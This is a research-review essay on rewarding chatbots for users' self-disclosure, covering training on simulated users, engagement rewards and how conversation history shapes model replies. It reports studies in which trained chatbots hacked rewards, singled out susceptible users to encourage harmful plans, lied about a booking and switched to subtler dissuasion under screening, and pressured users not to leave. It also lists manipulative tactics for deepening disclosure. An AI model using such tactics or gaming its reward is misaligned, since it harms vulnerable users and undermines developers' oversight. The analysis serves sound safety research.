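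This kind of reward also can't work directly on real users, because computing the gap requires a full set of facts that nobody has for a real person. The researchers had these facts for the simulated client because they had supplied them. A depth score needs only the transcript, so it is much more practical as a reward for live conversations, even though it can't show what the user left out.

### Rewarding how the user feels

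*RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), from a separate team at Tencent, bases the chatbot's reward on the simulated user's mood and ignores disclosure. The simulated user is a language model given a personality, a problem and a goal for the conversation. After each chatbot reply, it works out how that person would feel and updates an emotion score from 0 to 100. The reward for the whole conversation is the final score divided by 100.

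Training with this reward raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test of emotional support. Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.4. On casual conversation, which the training hadn't covered, the small model improved from 37.8 to 62.1, well short of Gemini's 83.3. By default, DeepSeek-V3 simulated the users in both training and testing, so some of the improvement may come from learning what DeepSeek-V3 responds to.

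The researchers call the reward verifiable because each change in emotion follows from explicit reasoning about the simulated person. In reinforcement learning, the word usually has a stronger meaning, for example that a maths answer can be checked against the correct one. Consistent reasoning about a simulated person doesn't guarantee that a real person would feel the same way.

Rewards for mood and depth can favour different replies. Suppose the nurse has mentioned that she cries before work, and the chatbot can either ask what she dreads or suggest a film. The question may make her feel worse for a while but get a deeper answer, so a reward based on the depth of her next message would favour it. The film might cheer her up without her disclosing anything more. The mood reward uses only the final score, so it doesn't penalise the painful question if she recovers before the conversation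 ends. But the simulated conversations lasted at most ten turns, which leaves little time to recover.

A mood reward can still change how much a chatbot discloses. During training, the most successful version of the model came to use "deep empathy" more than eight times as often, and it also gave more praise. Deep empathy, as the researchers define it, includes agreeing by disclosing something and telling a story of one's own. It also includes restating the user's problem and recognizing what the user really wants, so the increase may have come mainly from these last two.

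### From simulated users to real ones

DeepSAGE, RPS and RLVER all learned from simulated users, who cost little and can't be harmed but may be too cooperative. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) argues that cooperative simulated clients create false signs of progress in therapy, because tests reward the counsellor for the client's compliance. Similarly, if a simulated user opens up whenever asked, a disclosure reward would score almost any personal question highly.

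Making the simulated user more reserved doesn't automatically solve this. In *RLVER*, Wang and colleagues tested a version that was more demanding and expressed its feelings and needs less often. The best model trained with this version scored 66.4 on the standard test, compared with 79.2 for the best model trained with the original. It also did worse when the test used the reserved version (44.7 against 59.6). They attribute this to reserved users giving a weak model too little feedback to learn from. If so, developers have a practical reason to train on talkative users, and the resulting model will have had the least practice with people who are reluctant to disclose.

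No published training run appears to reward a chatbot for how deeply real users disclose, though a small study could have escaped notice and companies don't have to publish their rewards. A company could get a similar effect without reinforcement learning by testing several versions of a chatbot on its users, keeping the one with the deepest disclosures, and repeating this with every update. The score would still select the chatbot's behaviour, but more slowly.

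Outsiders can learn something from how deployed chatbots behave. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) applies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that best explains observed behaviour, to transcripts from companion chatbots and GPT-4.1. In exploratory comparisons, GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions of users at high psychological risk, and Replika, a companion app, gave more advice to users who were strongly attached to it. But the inferred reward isn't necessarily the one a company used. A chatbot could have learned to ask many personal questions from a depth score, from users' ratings or from imitating human conversations, and the transcripts might look much the same.

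## What a policy learns when depth is rewarded

A chatbot trained to get deep disclosures might learn to extract confessions from people without helping them. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. The reward depends on how deep a disclosure is, not on how the chatbot brought it about.
2. Several tactics make disclosures deeper.
3. Some of these tactics are easier to learn than being helpful, or deepen disclosures more.
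4. Training finds them.

No published training run has rewarded the depth of real users' disclosures, so the evidence is indirect and comes from related rewards, such as conversation length and user ratings.

The first premise is true almost by definition, because the same message earns the same reward whether the nurse feels understood or guilty. A judge that sees the whole conversation could give a lower score after a pushy reply, but the developer would then be rewarding more than depth.

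### Six ways to deepen disclosure

A policy could deepen users' disclosures in at least six ways:

- It can ask more personal questions.
- It can invent confessions of its own, so that users feel they owe one in return.
- It can validate whatever users say, including false beliefs and bad plans, so that confiding never feels risky.
- It can keep returning to whatever upsets them. A user who feels better and wants to talk about dinner sends shallower messages, so her recovery lowers the reward.
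- It can discourage users from changing the subject or leaving.
- It can learn which users are lonely or easily swayed, and use the other tactics mainly on them.

The first two have the best evidence. Personal questions raise depth almost automatically, and Alexa users volunteered more after the chatbot disclosed something. *Power of Words* (2025), a study of how language models can draw out private information, also cites evidence that an emotional, human-like style makes people more inclined to disclose.

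*Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) describes an experiment with chatbots designed to extract personal information. In it, 39 of the 40 people whose chatbot used a strategy based on benefits to the user disclosed some, as did 40 of the 43 whose chatbot relied on social reciprocity, compared with 12 of the 50 who filled in a form. The researchers added the form after the main study, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but a gap this large is hard to explain without the chatbots. These counts are closer to a measure of sensitivity than of depth, but the researchers also found that people gave the chatbots more detailed and in-depth information than they wrote on the form.

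Some chatbots already discourage people from leaving. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), researchers had a language model play the user and say goodbye, and collected 200 replies from each of six companion apps. Human coders sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics, including implying that the chatbot would be hurt, pressing the user to answer, and ignoring the goodbye. A policy rewarded for depth wouldn't have to learn such replies from scratch, though the study doesn't show that they deepen disclosure or that any company trained for them.

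### Three replies to one message

Suppose the nurse writes that she is dreading tomorrow's shift and asks how to swap it. The table lists three replies the chatbot could send, with invented figures for the average depth of her next message, from 0 to 3, and for how much each reply benefits her, where 0 means no effect.

| Reply | Depth of her next message | Benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| A: explains how to request a swap | 0.8 | +1 |
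| B: asks what she is dreading | 1.9 | +0.5 |
| C: implies that it will be hurt if she keeps her feelings to herself | 2.3 | −1 |

A policy that maximizes depth picks C, the only harmful reply, and ranks A last although it helps most.

Whether real replies resemble these is the most doubtful part of the argument. A defender of depth rewards could say that people confide in those who help them and walk away from those who make them feel guilty, so helpful replies should win in the long run. This can be true, but it depends on how far ahead the training looks. Suppose the chatbot always sends the same kind of reply, and after each answer 95% of users carry on with A, 90% with B and 80% with C. With a discount γ on later rewards, the expected total is:

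depth / (1 − γ × share who carry on)

If only the next message counts (γ = 0), C scores highest. If all messages count equally (γ = 1), B scores highest, with a total of 19 against 16 for A and 11.5 for C. The highest-scoring option changes from C to B when γ is about 0.73.

But guilt might also keep people from leaving. If 95% of users continued after C as well, its total would be 46, and C would score highest at every discount. So the third premise depends on whether manipulative replies drive people away, and no study has measured this together with depth and benefit. A doesn't score highest at any discount in either version, because answering a practical question well gives the nurse little reason to confide.

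### Rewards based on users' behaviour

The closest large experiments with real users rewarded chatbots for keeping people talking or pleasing them. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) experimented on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. They trained small models to predict how a user would react to a reply, then used these models to re-rank four candidate replies without changing the chatbot itself.

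In a 30-day experiment, they compared three versions of the reward with the same chatbot without any:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that predicted whether people would continue produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points, so the difference between the first two rows is probably real. Longer conversations evidently don't always bring an equal improvement in retention.

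In its simplest form, the first reward counts a reply as engaging if the user answers at all. Reply C would count as a success even if the nurse wrote back only to apologize. Irvine and colleagues didn't report whether the favoured replies were funnier or kinder, or made the conversation harder to leave, and conversation length and retention don't measure whether users were better off. Their results support only a modest version of the fourth premise, which is that using a signal from users to select among even four candidate replies changes what users do. Choosing among 16 candidates instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 13.6%.

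*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward based on the predicted chance that a user would respond with a "Love" reaction. The researchers tested two weights for this reward in a deployed chatbot, with at least a million prompts for each version. The moderate weight raised the rate of Love reactions by 9.7% and the aggressive one by 28%. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where people are also likely to disclose a lot.

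The aggressive version also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to react warmly to a warm goodbye. This is reward hacking, raising the reward in a way the developer didn't want. A reward for conversation length would have discouraged the same behaviour. It is therefore risky to predict exactly what a depth reward would teach from what another reward taught, even if both can be exploited.

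### Training that singles out susceptible users

Simulated users allow a more direct test of whether training leads to harmful tactics. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by another model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated it highly if it supported them. The chatbot was safe at first, but after a few rounds of training it encouraged drug use, theft and violence.

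The training method had no special way of searching for such replies and relied on random variation in what the model wrote, so small shifts towards the rewarded behaviour were enough for learning to begin. Rare replies can matter for the same reason. If one reply in 1,000 resembles reply C, a training run that samples 50,000 replies will include about 50 like it, and training will make them more common if they earn high rewards.

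Williams and colleagues then made only some users susceptible. Even when they were 2% of users, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Each conversation came with a description of the user's character, which gave the model unusually clear information. But the effect persisted when the susceptible users weren't described as gullible.

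This kind of targeting would be hard to see in averages. If a chatbot sent reply B to 98% of users and reply C to the other 2%, average benefit would be 0.47, compared with 0.50 if everyone got B. Standard tests may miss it too, since the models in these experiments often scored no worse than before on tests of toxicity and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong).

The main limitation is that the researchers built the exploitable ratings into the simulation. The experiment shows that training can find a harmful tactic that works, but not how often such tactics work on real people. The researchers argue, reasonably, that a small minority of susceptible users would be enough for training to find one. Training on a depth reward would probably involve such a minority too, since some people are more likely than others to open up when a chatbot says it is hurt.

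### Does training for warmth make chatbots less accurate?

A depth reward would probably also favour warmth, as people tend to confide more in a warm partner. But training a model to be warm can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style and trained five models to imitate them. On questions with known answers, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

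If a depth reward had the same side effect, a chatbot could become least reliable just when it got someone to open up. But these models learned from rewritten examples rather than from a reward, and researchers disagree about whether warmth caused the errors.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked this by training three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and accuracy stayed about the same or improved. (The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, included this check for only two models.) In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained three models on conversations from the same public collection, but left the replies' tone unchanged in one version. Models trained on the unchanged replies still got worse at many tasks, often by as much as with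 warm replies. On a test of common misconceptions, for example, Llama's accuracy fell by nine points in both versions. Shi and colleagues mostly blame the mismatch between long chats in training and short factual questions in the tests.

Both could be partly right. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations and only small models, so their training may have done more general damage, which could hide a smaller effect of warmth. Their sycophancy test also could not have detected much harm, because the models gave non-sycophantic answers only about 4% to 6% of the time before training.

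Their paper also includes a small experiment closer to a depth reward. They trained one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded empathy. It became more empathetic but worse at recalling facts, and more likely to contradict its own beliefs under pressure. This was a single run without a neutral version for comparison, so the training process, rather than the empathy reward, could again be responsible. Still, the result suggests that rewarding a caring style can worsen behavior that the reward doesn't measure.

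### Limiting how far the model can drift

Developers usually don't let a policy chase a reward without limit. A common method subtracts a penalty when the policy's replies become too different from the original model's. If π₀ is the original model's probability of sending a reply, the best policy under this penalty has probabilities proportional to:

π₀(reply) × e^(reward / β)

The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to the original model. Suppose the original model sends A 70% of the time, B 29% and C 1%, and the reward is the depth of the nurse's next message.

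| | A | B | C | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.84 |
| Strong limit (β = 1) | 43% | 54% | 3% | 0.67 |
| Weak limit (β = 0.1) | 0% | 35% | 65% | −0.48 |

A strong limit on how far the policy can move from the original model helps by keeping C rare. But C still becomes almost three times as common, and average benefit falls, because the limit doesn't change the direction in which the policy moves. The limit is also useful only if the original model is worth staying close to. A companion chatbot that already tries to make users feel guilty for leaving would be a worse starting point.

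The Love-reaction experiment fits this pattern, since the reward hacking was most visible with the aggressive weight. Another way to restrain a model is to mix safety examples into its training data. Williams and colleagues tried this with up to 75% safety data. It did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, although the models scored better on safety tests. A developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

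### Caps and target levels

A cap stops the reward from rising once disclosure reaches a chosen depth, so the policy gains nothing from pushing people towards their worst memories. With a cap of 1.5 on the averages, A earns 0.8, while B and C both earn 1.5. The policy no longer has an incentive to prefer C over B, but the cap doesn't penalize C, so the policy could settle on either.

If the cap applies to each message instead of the average, C can score higher than B instead of tying with it. Suppose B gets a level 2 answer nine times in ten and a level 1 answer the rest of the time, while C gets level 2 seven times in ten and level 3 the rest of the time. The averages are still 1.9 and 2.3, but after capping, B earns 1.45 and C earns 1.5, because C never gets an answer below level 2.

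A target level does better here. If the reward is closeness to 1.5, and each answer has the average depth for its reply, A scores −0.7, B −0.4 and C −0.8, so the policy picks B. But C loses only because it pushes depth past the target. A milder hint of hurt that brought depth to 1.6 would score −0.1 and beat all three. The target prevents extreme depth, but it can also teach the policy how much pressure to apply.

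### Counting only what users volunteer

Rewarding only unprompted disclosure would stop a chatbot from earning points by asking personal questions. One possible way to do this is to use Ravichander and Black's rule, which doesn't count direct answers.

It makes matters worse in the toy case. B, the caring question, now earns nothing because the nurse's disclosure is a direct answer, and it drops from second place to last, behind A, which still earns 0.8. C, the manipulative reply, isn't a question, so her response counts as volunteered and earns the full 2.3. C therefore wins by more than before. A policy could also draw out disclosures that count as volunteered by inventing confessions or making remarks like "I sometimes wonder what you aren't telling me."

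Almost every chatbot reply, even a kind one, invites some disclosure. If the developer called a disclosure prompted whenever the chatbot did anything to invite it, the label would not separate fair invitations from unfair ones. To do that, the scorer would have to judge the chatbot's conduct.

### Penalties on the chatbot's conduct

A conduct penalty targets the tactic itself. Suppose a judge flags C 90% of the time and B, by mistake, 5% of the time, and each flag subtracts one point. C then scores 1.4 on average and B scores 1.85, so the penalty works. But suppose the policy finds a subtler version of C, such as "I'll be here if you ever decide to trust me." If this version gets answers with an average depth of 2.1 and the judge flags it 10% of the time, it scores 2.0, which is higher than B.

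Subtracting more than four points per flag would put B ahead again, but only because the judge flags the subtle reply more often than the caring question. If it flagged both equally often, no penalty would put B ahead.

Williams and colleagues saw a policy make this kind of switch. In another of their settings, a chatbot with a broken booking tool learned to tell users that it had booked their trip. When the researchers had GPT-4o-mini screen the training conversations and remove those with harmful behaviour, the chatbot stopped lying but began talking users out of the booking, which was harder to detect. Screening often reduced harmful behaviour, but none of the four screening methods they tried was clearly best. Reading a model's reasoning may not help much, since their trained models usually justified harmful replies as good for the user.

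A strict penalty can also make a chatbot cold. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over whole conversations, told eight models to be more factual. All eight became less sycophantic, but seven of them failed more often to give support when it was appropriate, and about half of the new failures were severe. *FIGS* used an instruction, not a training penalty, but a penalty on validation could easily have the same effect. For example, a chatbot might avoid flattery by responding to a disclosure of a suicide attempt with a list of facts when the person needed support.

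The judge also needs to see more than one exchange. In *FIGS*, 94% of sycophancy failures came after the chatbot's first reply. A sympathetic question about the nurse's shift is fine once, but may not be if the chatbot asks it every night for a month.

A developer can rule out some tactics without a judge. In one of the questioning styles in the legal experiment by Wang and colleagues, the language model confronts people with gaps in their story, and a developer could delete that style. But the model would still write each question, and it could be confrontational even in a style meant to be gentle.

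### Rewarding later well-being

The most direct repair is to reward what the developer actually wants, which is for people to be better off. Rewarding benefit alone would make A the best reply. Depth could also keep some weight:

reward = w × depth + (1 − w) × benefit

With the figures above, the policy picks A if w is below about 0.31, B if it is between 0.31 and 0.79, and C if it is higher. So a depth reward can be safe when paired with a good measure of benefit. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest training that rewards warmth and accuracy together, and Shi and colleagues suggest something similar for empathy. Neither paper tests the idea, and accuracy is much easier to measure than benefit.

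Benefit may appear only weeks later, after hundreds of replies and many unrelated events. If the nurse feels better in a month, the cause could be reply B, a new manager or better weather. Irvine and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem with retention. They call it expensive and difficult to measure, which is partly why they trained on quicker signals.

A policy can also game a delayed reward that relies on what users report. People who have come to depend on a chatbot may say it helps them, so a policy could learn to make users grateful without making them better off. Asking users about dependence and contacting people who have left the app would catch some of these cases.

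For these reasons, later well-being is more practical for choosing between a few versions of a chatbot than for rewarding individual replies. A simple trial would need about 1,570 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, which is feasible for companies that already run experiments on tens of thousands of users. A trial of this size could still miss serious harm to 2% of participants, so the developer would also have to look separately at the people most likely to be susceptible.

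## Disclosure over the course of a conversation

The nurse might tell a chatbot that she cries before every shift and then move on to her holiday plans, or she might spend an hour talking only about the crying. The message about crying gets the same score either way. To tell the two conversations apart, a researcher has to look at the disclosure trajectory, the sequence of depths across the turns of a conversation or across sessions.

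### Measures of a trajectory

A researcher can describe a trajectory with six measures:

- **Level** is the average depth of the user's messages.
- **Peak** is the depth of the deepest message.
- **Time at depth** is the share of messages at or above a chosen depth.
- **Slope** is the average change in depth per turn, taken from the straight line that best fits the scores.
- **Return** is the number of shallow messages after the last deep one.
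- **Who deepens first** is whether the user reached each new depth before or after the chatbot invited it.

Here are two invented conversations, scored from 0 to 3, with 2 and 3 counting as deep. The chatbot replies after each message, and each reply's score measures how personal an answer it invites.

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb: user's message | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
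| Climb: chatbot's reply | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Arc: user's message | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Arc: chatbot's reply | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If *d*<sub>t</sub> is the depth of the user's message in turn *t*, the slope is:

slope = Σ(*t* − mean of *t*)(*d*<sub>t</sub> − mean of *d*) / Σ(*t* − mean of *t*)²

For the climb this is 20 / 42 = 0.48. For the arc, the rise and the fall cancel out.

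| Measure | Climb | Arc |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Peak | 3 | 3 |
| Time at depth | 4 of 8 messages | 4 of 8 messages |
| Slope | +0.48 per turn | 0 |
| Return | 0 messages | 2 messages |
| Who deepens first | The chatbot, at every level | The user, at every level |

The two users have the same level, peak and time at depth because these measures ignore order, and the users' messages have the same eight scores in a different order. A company that tracked only average depth could not distinguish a chatbot that led a user to her deepest disclosure from one that followed a user as she disclosed more and then less.

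The other measures have weaknesses too. If the user in the climb adds "Thanks, good night", which scores 0, the slope falls from 0.48 to 0.23 and the return rises from 0 to 1, although she has only said goodbye. Requiring at least two shallow messages before counting a return is therefore safer. The peak depends on a single score, so one mistaken 3 can raise it from 0 to 3, while the same mistake raises the average of eight messages by only 0.375.

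Whether the user or the chatbot deepens the conversation first is the hardest to measure, because it requires comparing the intimacy of a question with the depth of a statement, which are measured on different scales. It is also independent of the shape of disclosure over the conversation, since a user could climb to level 3 without any encouragement and a chatbot could push someone through an arc.

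Disclosure slopes within and across sessions can also differ. Someone who starts each evening's conversation with small talk and ends it with a confession has a steep slope within each session but no slope across the month.

### The same message after different histories

A trajectory may also affect how the chatbot behaves. Kwok and colleagues built their simulated users to test this. They call the method Trajectory-based Disclosure Evaluation, or TraDE, and it works as follows:

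1. A language model plays a person with one of six topics, such as career or family, and one of seven lasting vulnerabilities from schema therapy, such as shame or a fear of abandonment.
2. This simulated user talks to the chatbot under test and follows a fixed sequence of depths from level 1 (public) to level 4 (emotional vulnerability).
3. The researchers then add a test message, called a probe, at each of the four levels. The probes are the same whichever sequence came before.
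4. A panel of LLM judges scores the chatbot's replies on 26 measures of behaviour.

The measures come from three benchmarks. AnthroBench covers humanlike behaviour, such as claiming to be a person or building a relationship. INTIMA covers replies that encourage companionship and replies that keep boundaries. ELEPHANT covers social sycophancy in advice, including whether the model validates the user or accepts their framing of a problem.

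The main experiment compared two pairs of histories. In the first pair, one user climbed gradually to level 4 and the other stayed at level 4 throughout. In the second, one user started at level 4 and came down to level 1, while the other stayed at level 1 throughout. The two histories in each pair therefore ended at the same depth. Across four models, 26 measures, four probes and two pairs, 119 of 832 comparisons (14.3%) showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

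History affected even the replies to level 1 probes, where 14.9% of comparisons differed. The most sensitive measure was whether the model accepted the user's framing, which differed in 18 of 32 comparisons. In one example, the simulated user talked about focusing on work and climbing. Qwen3-32B praised this as a smart way to manage energy when the user's earlier disclosures had deepened gradually, but when they had been deep throughout, it called the same explanation a "shield" against what the user was really feeling.

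The second reply could be perceptive or presumptuous, depending on what the user had said before. A chatbot that forgot a confession as soon as the subject changed would be a poor listener, so such a difference is not a fault in itself. But a test using isolated messages can miss how a chatbot treats someone who has already confided in it.

Kwok and colleagues analyzed their data more carefully than the researchers did in several of the experiments on people. For each model and sequence, they ran three conversations for each of 42 combinations of topic and vulnerability, or 126 in total. They averaged each set of three before testing, so they didn't treat related conversations as independent. But each comparison had only 42 pairs, so the tests may have missed small effects in some of the 713 comparisons that showed no significant difference.

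### What in the history matters?

Kwok and colleagues then changed one property of the history at a time.

| What differed between the histories | Comparisons with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| Peak depth only | 5 of 416 and 8 of 416 |
| Position of the peak | 8 of 375 |
| Order of the messages | 5 of 416 and 1 of 416 |
| Average depth, with the same peak | 10 of 1,248 |
| Depth and time at depth together | 85 of 416 |

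They conclude that accumulated exposure to deep disclosure matters more than any single deep moment or the order of disclosures. The result for average depth seems to contradict this, because spending more time on deep disclosure also raises the average.

The sequences suggest an explanation. In one of the peak tests, the user sent either three messages at level 2, one at level 2 and one at level 3, or one at level 4. All other messages were at level 1, so the average was always 1.375. The tests of average depth kept the peak the same and added a few level 2 messages, which moved the average by only a fraction of a level. By contrast, the sequences that varied both depth and time at depth ranged from one message at level 2 (average 1.125) to five at level 4 (average 2.875).

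So the tests of peak and average depth found few differences partly because they changed the history much less. The evidence supports the more modest conclusion that a long stretch of deep disclosure changes how these models behave, while a brief one mostly doesn't. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate the effect of the disclosures' depth from that of their duration or recency.

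The test of order is fairer because its sequences included many deep messages. But every rising sequence ended with a level 3 message and a level 4 message, and every falling one ended with two level 1 messages. Order seems to matter little when the ending is the same. The test doesn't show how a chatbot would treat the users in the climb and the arc, whose conversations end at opposite depths.

### When the user steps back

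Another experiment tested whether the effect of deep disclosure fades. A simulated user climbed to level 4 over seven messages and then sent four messages at level 1, while a second user stayed at level 1 throughout. Right after the climb, 38 of the 104 combinations of model and measure differed between the two users. After the four shallow messages, 30 of the 38 differences were still detectable, and the median difference was 58% of its original size.

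Some of that decline probably comes from how the researchers chose which differences to follow, rather than from forgetting. They followed only those that were significant at the start, which are more likely to have been overestimated by chance, so a second measurement would tend to be smaller anyway. The evidence that the differences persisted is therefore more convincing than the exact rate of decline.

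In one of these conversations, the simulated user told GPT-5.6 Sol about panic attacks while working on a project, then moved on to schedules and portfolio requirements. When the user later needed to find the project's rubric, the model advised them to stop and ground themselves if searching set off another attack. A user might find this thoughtful or feel unable to change the subject. Kwok and colleagues don't know which, because no real users read the replies.

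They also compared eight models with human supporters from the Emotional Support Conversation corpus, a collection of text chats between people seeking help and people giving it. Real people don't follow a set sequence, so they used dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one sequence to fit another without changing its order. They kept a human conversation only if it matched the intended sequence more closely than 95% of shuffled conversations did.

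All eight models scored higher than the human supporters on six of ten behaviours, including empathy, validation and agreement, regardless of trajectory. The table instead shows how many models' behaviour changed over the conversation significantly differently from the humans'. "Arc" again means that depth rose and then fell.

| Behaviour (benchmark) | Rising depth | Falling depth | Arc |
|---|---|---|---|
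| Accepting the user's framing (ELEPHANT) | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Agreement or sycophancy (INTIMA) | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Validation (ELEPHANT) | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| Encouraging isolation (INTIMA) | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Empathy (AnthroBench) | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Validation (AnthroBench) | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| Relatability (AnthroBench) | 7 | 6 | 8 |
| Humanlike behaviour (INTIMA) | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Keeping the user engaged (INTIMA) | 8 | 7 | 8 |
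| Indirectness (ELEPHANT) | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Kwok and colleagues emphasize that for several behaviours, models differed from humans most consistently when users stepped back. In the first four rows, more models differed when depth fell than when it rose, but in the other six, more differed when it rose. Across all ten behaviours, models differed from humans in 57 of 80 cases when depth rose, 63 when it fell and 72 when it rose and then fell. Chatbots may therefore be especially weak at adjusting their agreement and acceptance of the user's framing when users step back, but this is not true of their behaviour in general.

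Two examples show how a human's and a model's responses can change differently over a conversation. A human supporter told someone that their anxiety about a test was valid, simply asked for the score when it came up, and returned to reassurance when the person criticized themselves. GPT-4.1 briskly encouraged a user about their tight budget before the user's deepest disclosure, and consoled them about the budget afterwards. The human supporter seems to have responded more to the latest message, though the conversations covered different topics.

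### What the simulation leaves out

The simulated users follow their sequence whatever the chatbot writes back. This keeps differences in user behaviour from affecting the comparison, but it also means that no chatbot in the study could lead a user to disclose more or less. TraDE therefore measures only how disclosure changes a chatbot's behaviour. It can't show who deepens the disclosure first, because the researchers decide that in advance.

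Some messages written for the lowest level, at which the judge detects no disclosure, are still sad. In a published example, a simulated user called Morgan begins at level 4 by worrying about losing touch with a brother called Alex. The last message, at level 1, gives the cities where Morgan's mother and Alex live and adds, "Dad passed so it's just us three." A chatbot that offered sympathy then would be responding to the current message rather than to an earlier one.

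This matters more for the comparison with human supporters, where the simulated and real users said different things, than for the main experiment, where the probes were identical. Some of the models' apparent failure to follow users back to shallow topics could be a reasonable response to users who hadn't really moved on from painful ones.

### People who return to a chatbot

Studies of real people can show whether disclosure deepens over time without a script. One of the longest is *A longitudinal study of human-chatbot relationships* (Skjuve, Følstad and colleagues, 2022), which followed 25 users of the companion app Replika for 12 weeks. According to Kwok and colleagues, it found that disclosure became more personal over repeated sessions. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* describes relationships that rose and fell with the rewards and drawbacks users perceived,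 rather than growing steadily.

These accounts are compatible, since average disclosure can rise while disclosure in individual relationships goes up and down. Everyday life was the most common topic, although users also discussed fears about their families and other private matters. Users who become able to confide in a chatbot evidently don't do so all the time. But the study covered only 25 people, all using the same companion app, so it can't show how common any particular path is.

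*Tailored to you* is a much larger and shorter study, in which 992 participants talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that received a summary of their survey answers, or one that knew nothing about them.

After each session, participants rated how intimate or deep the conversation had been on a 7-point scale. Ratings rose by about 0.11 points per session, or 0.44 between the first day and the last, and the rise didn't differ significantly between groups. The number of disclosures that an LLM judge counted also rose, by about 0.16 per session without memory or a survey and about 0.25 with memory. People whose chatbot remembered them therefore came to disclose more often without reporting a significantly greater increase in depth, though the count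 doesn't measure how deep their disclosures were.

The chatbot probably wasn't causing the rise in disclosure by dramatizing people's problems. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, the researchers noticed the model escalating the emotional content of conversations. They changed its instructions to prevent this before the main study, and disclosure still rose.

Familiarity may not be the only cause, though, because the researchers chose each day's topic, and the topics may have become more personal over the week. The first day was about what makes a relationship healthy, and the third was about boundaries with a particular person, which invites more personal answers. With topics like these, people could have disclosed more each day even to a chatbot they had never used before. Giving different people the topics in different orders would separate the two explanations.

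### Sudden changes between sessions

In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, 24 university students had ten daily conversations of about five minutes each with a voice agent that remembered earlier sessions. After each conversation, they rated five aspects of the relationship on 7-point scales.

Only comfort with disclosing rose reliably, by 0.081 points per session, or about 0.7 over the whole study. Familiarity hardly changed, and the rise in enjoyment was not significant. The comfort scale covers both a wide range of topics and personal matters, so it mixes breadth with depth. It also measures how willing people felt to disclose, rather than what they disclosed.

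The average rise hides some abrupt changes. The researchers called a change between sessions a crash if it was more than one standard deviation below the average change, and a surge if it was more than one above. Of 202 changes in comfort with disclosing, 18 were crashes and 32 were surges. Comfort returned to its earlier level after 13 of the crashes. Some recovery is expected, because an unusually low rating tends to be followed by a more typical one, but the crashes still show that a fitted line describes many individual relationships poorly.

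Memory may be one reason for these changes. Students who felt better remembered in one session tended to be more comfortable disclosing in the next. One student said that after the agent forgot their cat's name and repeated its questions, they stopped trying to build a relationship with it and treated it as speaking practice. A researcher with only that student's depth scores might have attributed the drop to boredom or a bad day.

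Such drops are also hard to detect from behaviour. The researchers trained a classifier on features of the students' words, voices and faces. It scored .07 at detecting crashes in comfort with disclosing when it used data up to and including the session of the crash, while random guessing would score about .09. It scored .20 when it used only earlier sessions, which might mean that people begin to withdraw before they report it. But the classifier had only 18 crashes to learn from, so this could easily be a chance result.

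### Is rising depth a warning?

People commonly seem to disclose more as they get used to a chatbot. Disclosure rose in all three groups of the five-day study, and comfort with disclosing rose over ten sessions in a different setting. Social penetration theory predicts the same pattern between people. However, some kinds of disclosure declined over the weeks among Lee's students and among the students who did therapy exercises with a chatbot.

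Rising disclosure depth is a poor warning sign when it is common among ordinary users, even if it is more common among users who come to harm. Suppose 2% of users will come to harm, and depth rises for 90% of them and 60% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 users, flagging every rise would identify 180 who will come to harm and 5,880 who won't. Only about 3% of the flagged users would come to harm, barely more than the 2% of all users.

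The five-day study also suggests that similar rises in disclosure can go with different outcomes. Self-rated depth rose at about the same rate in all three groups, but people whose chatbot had memory, or had no information about them, became less comfortable asking other people for advice. Those whose chatbot had their survey answers stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts as before. The rate at which disclosure rose would not have predicted this difference. The difference between the survey group and the group with no personalization was significant only for experts, and it needs replication.

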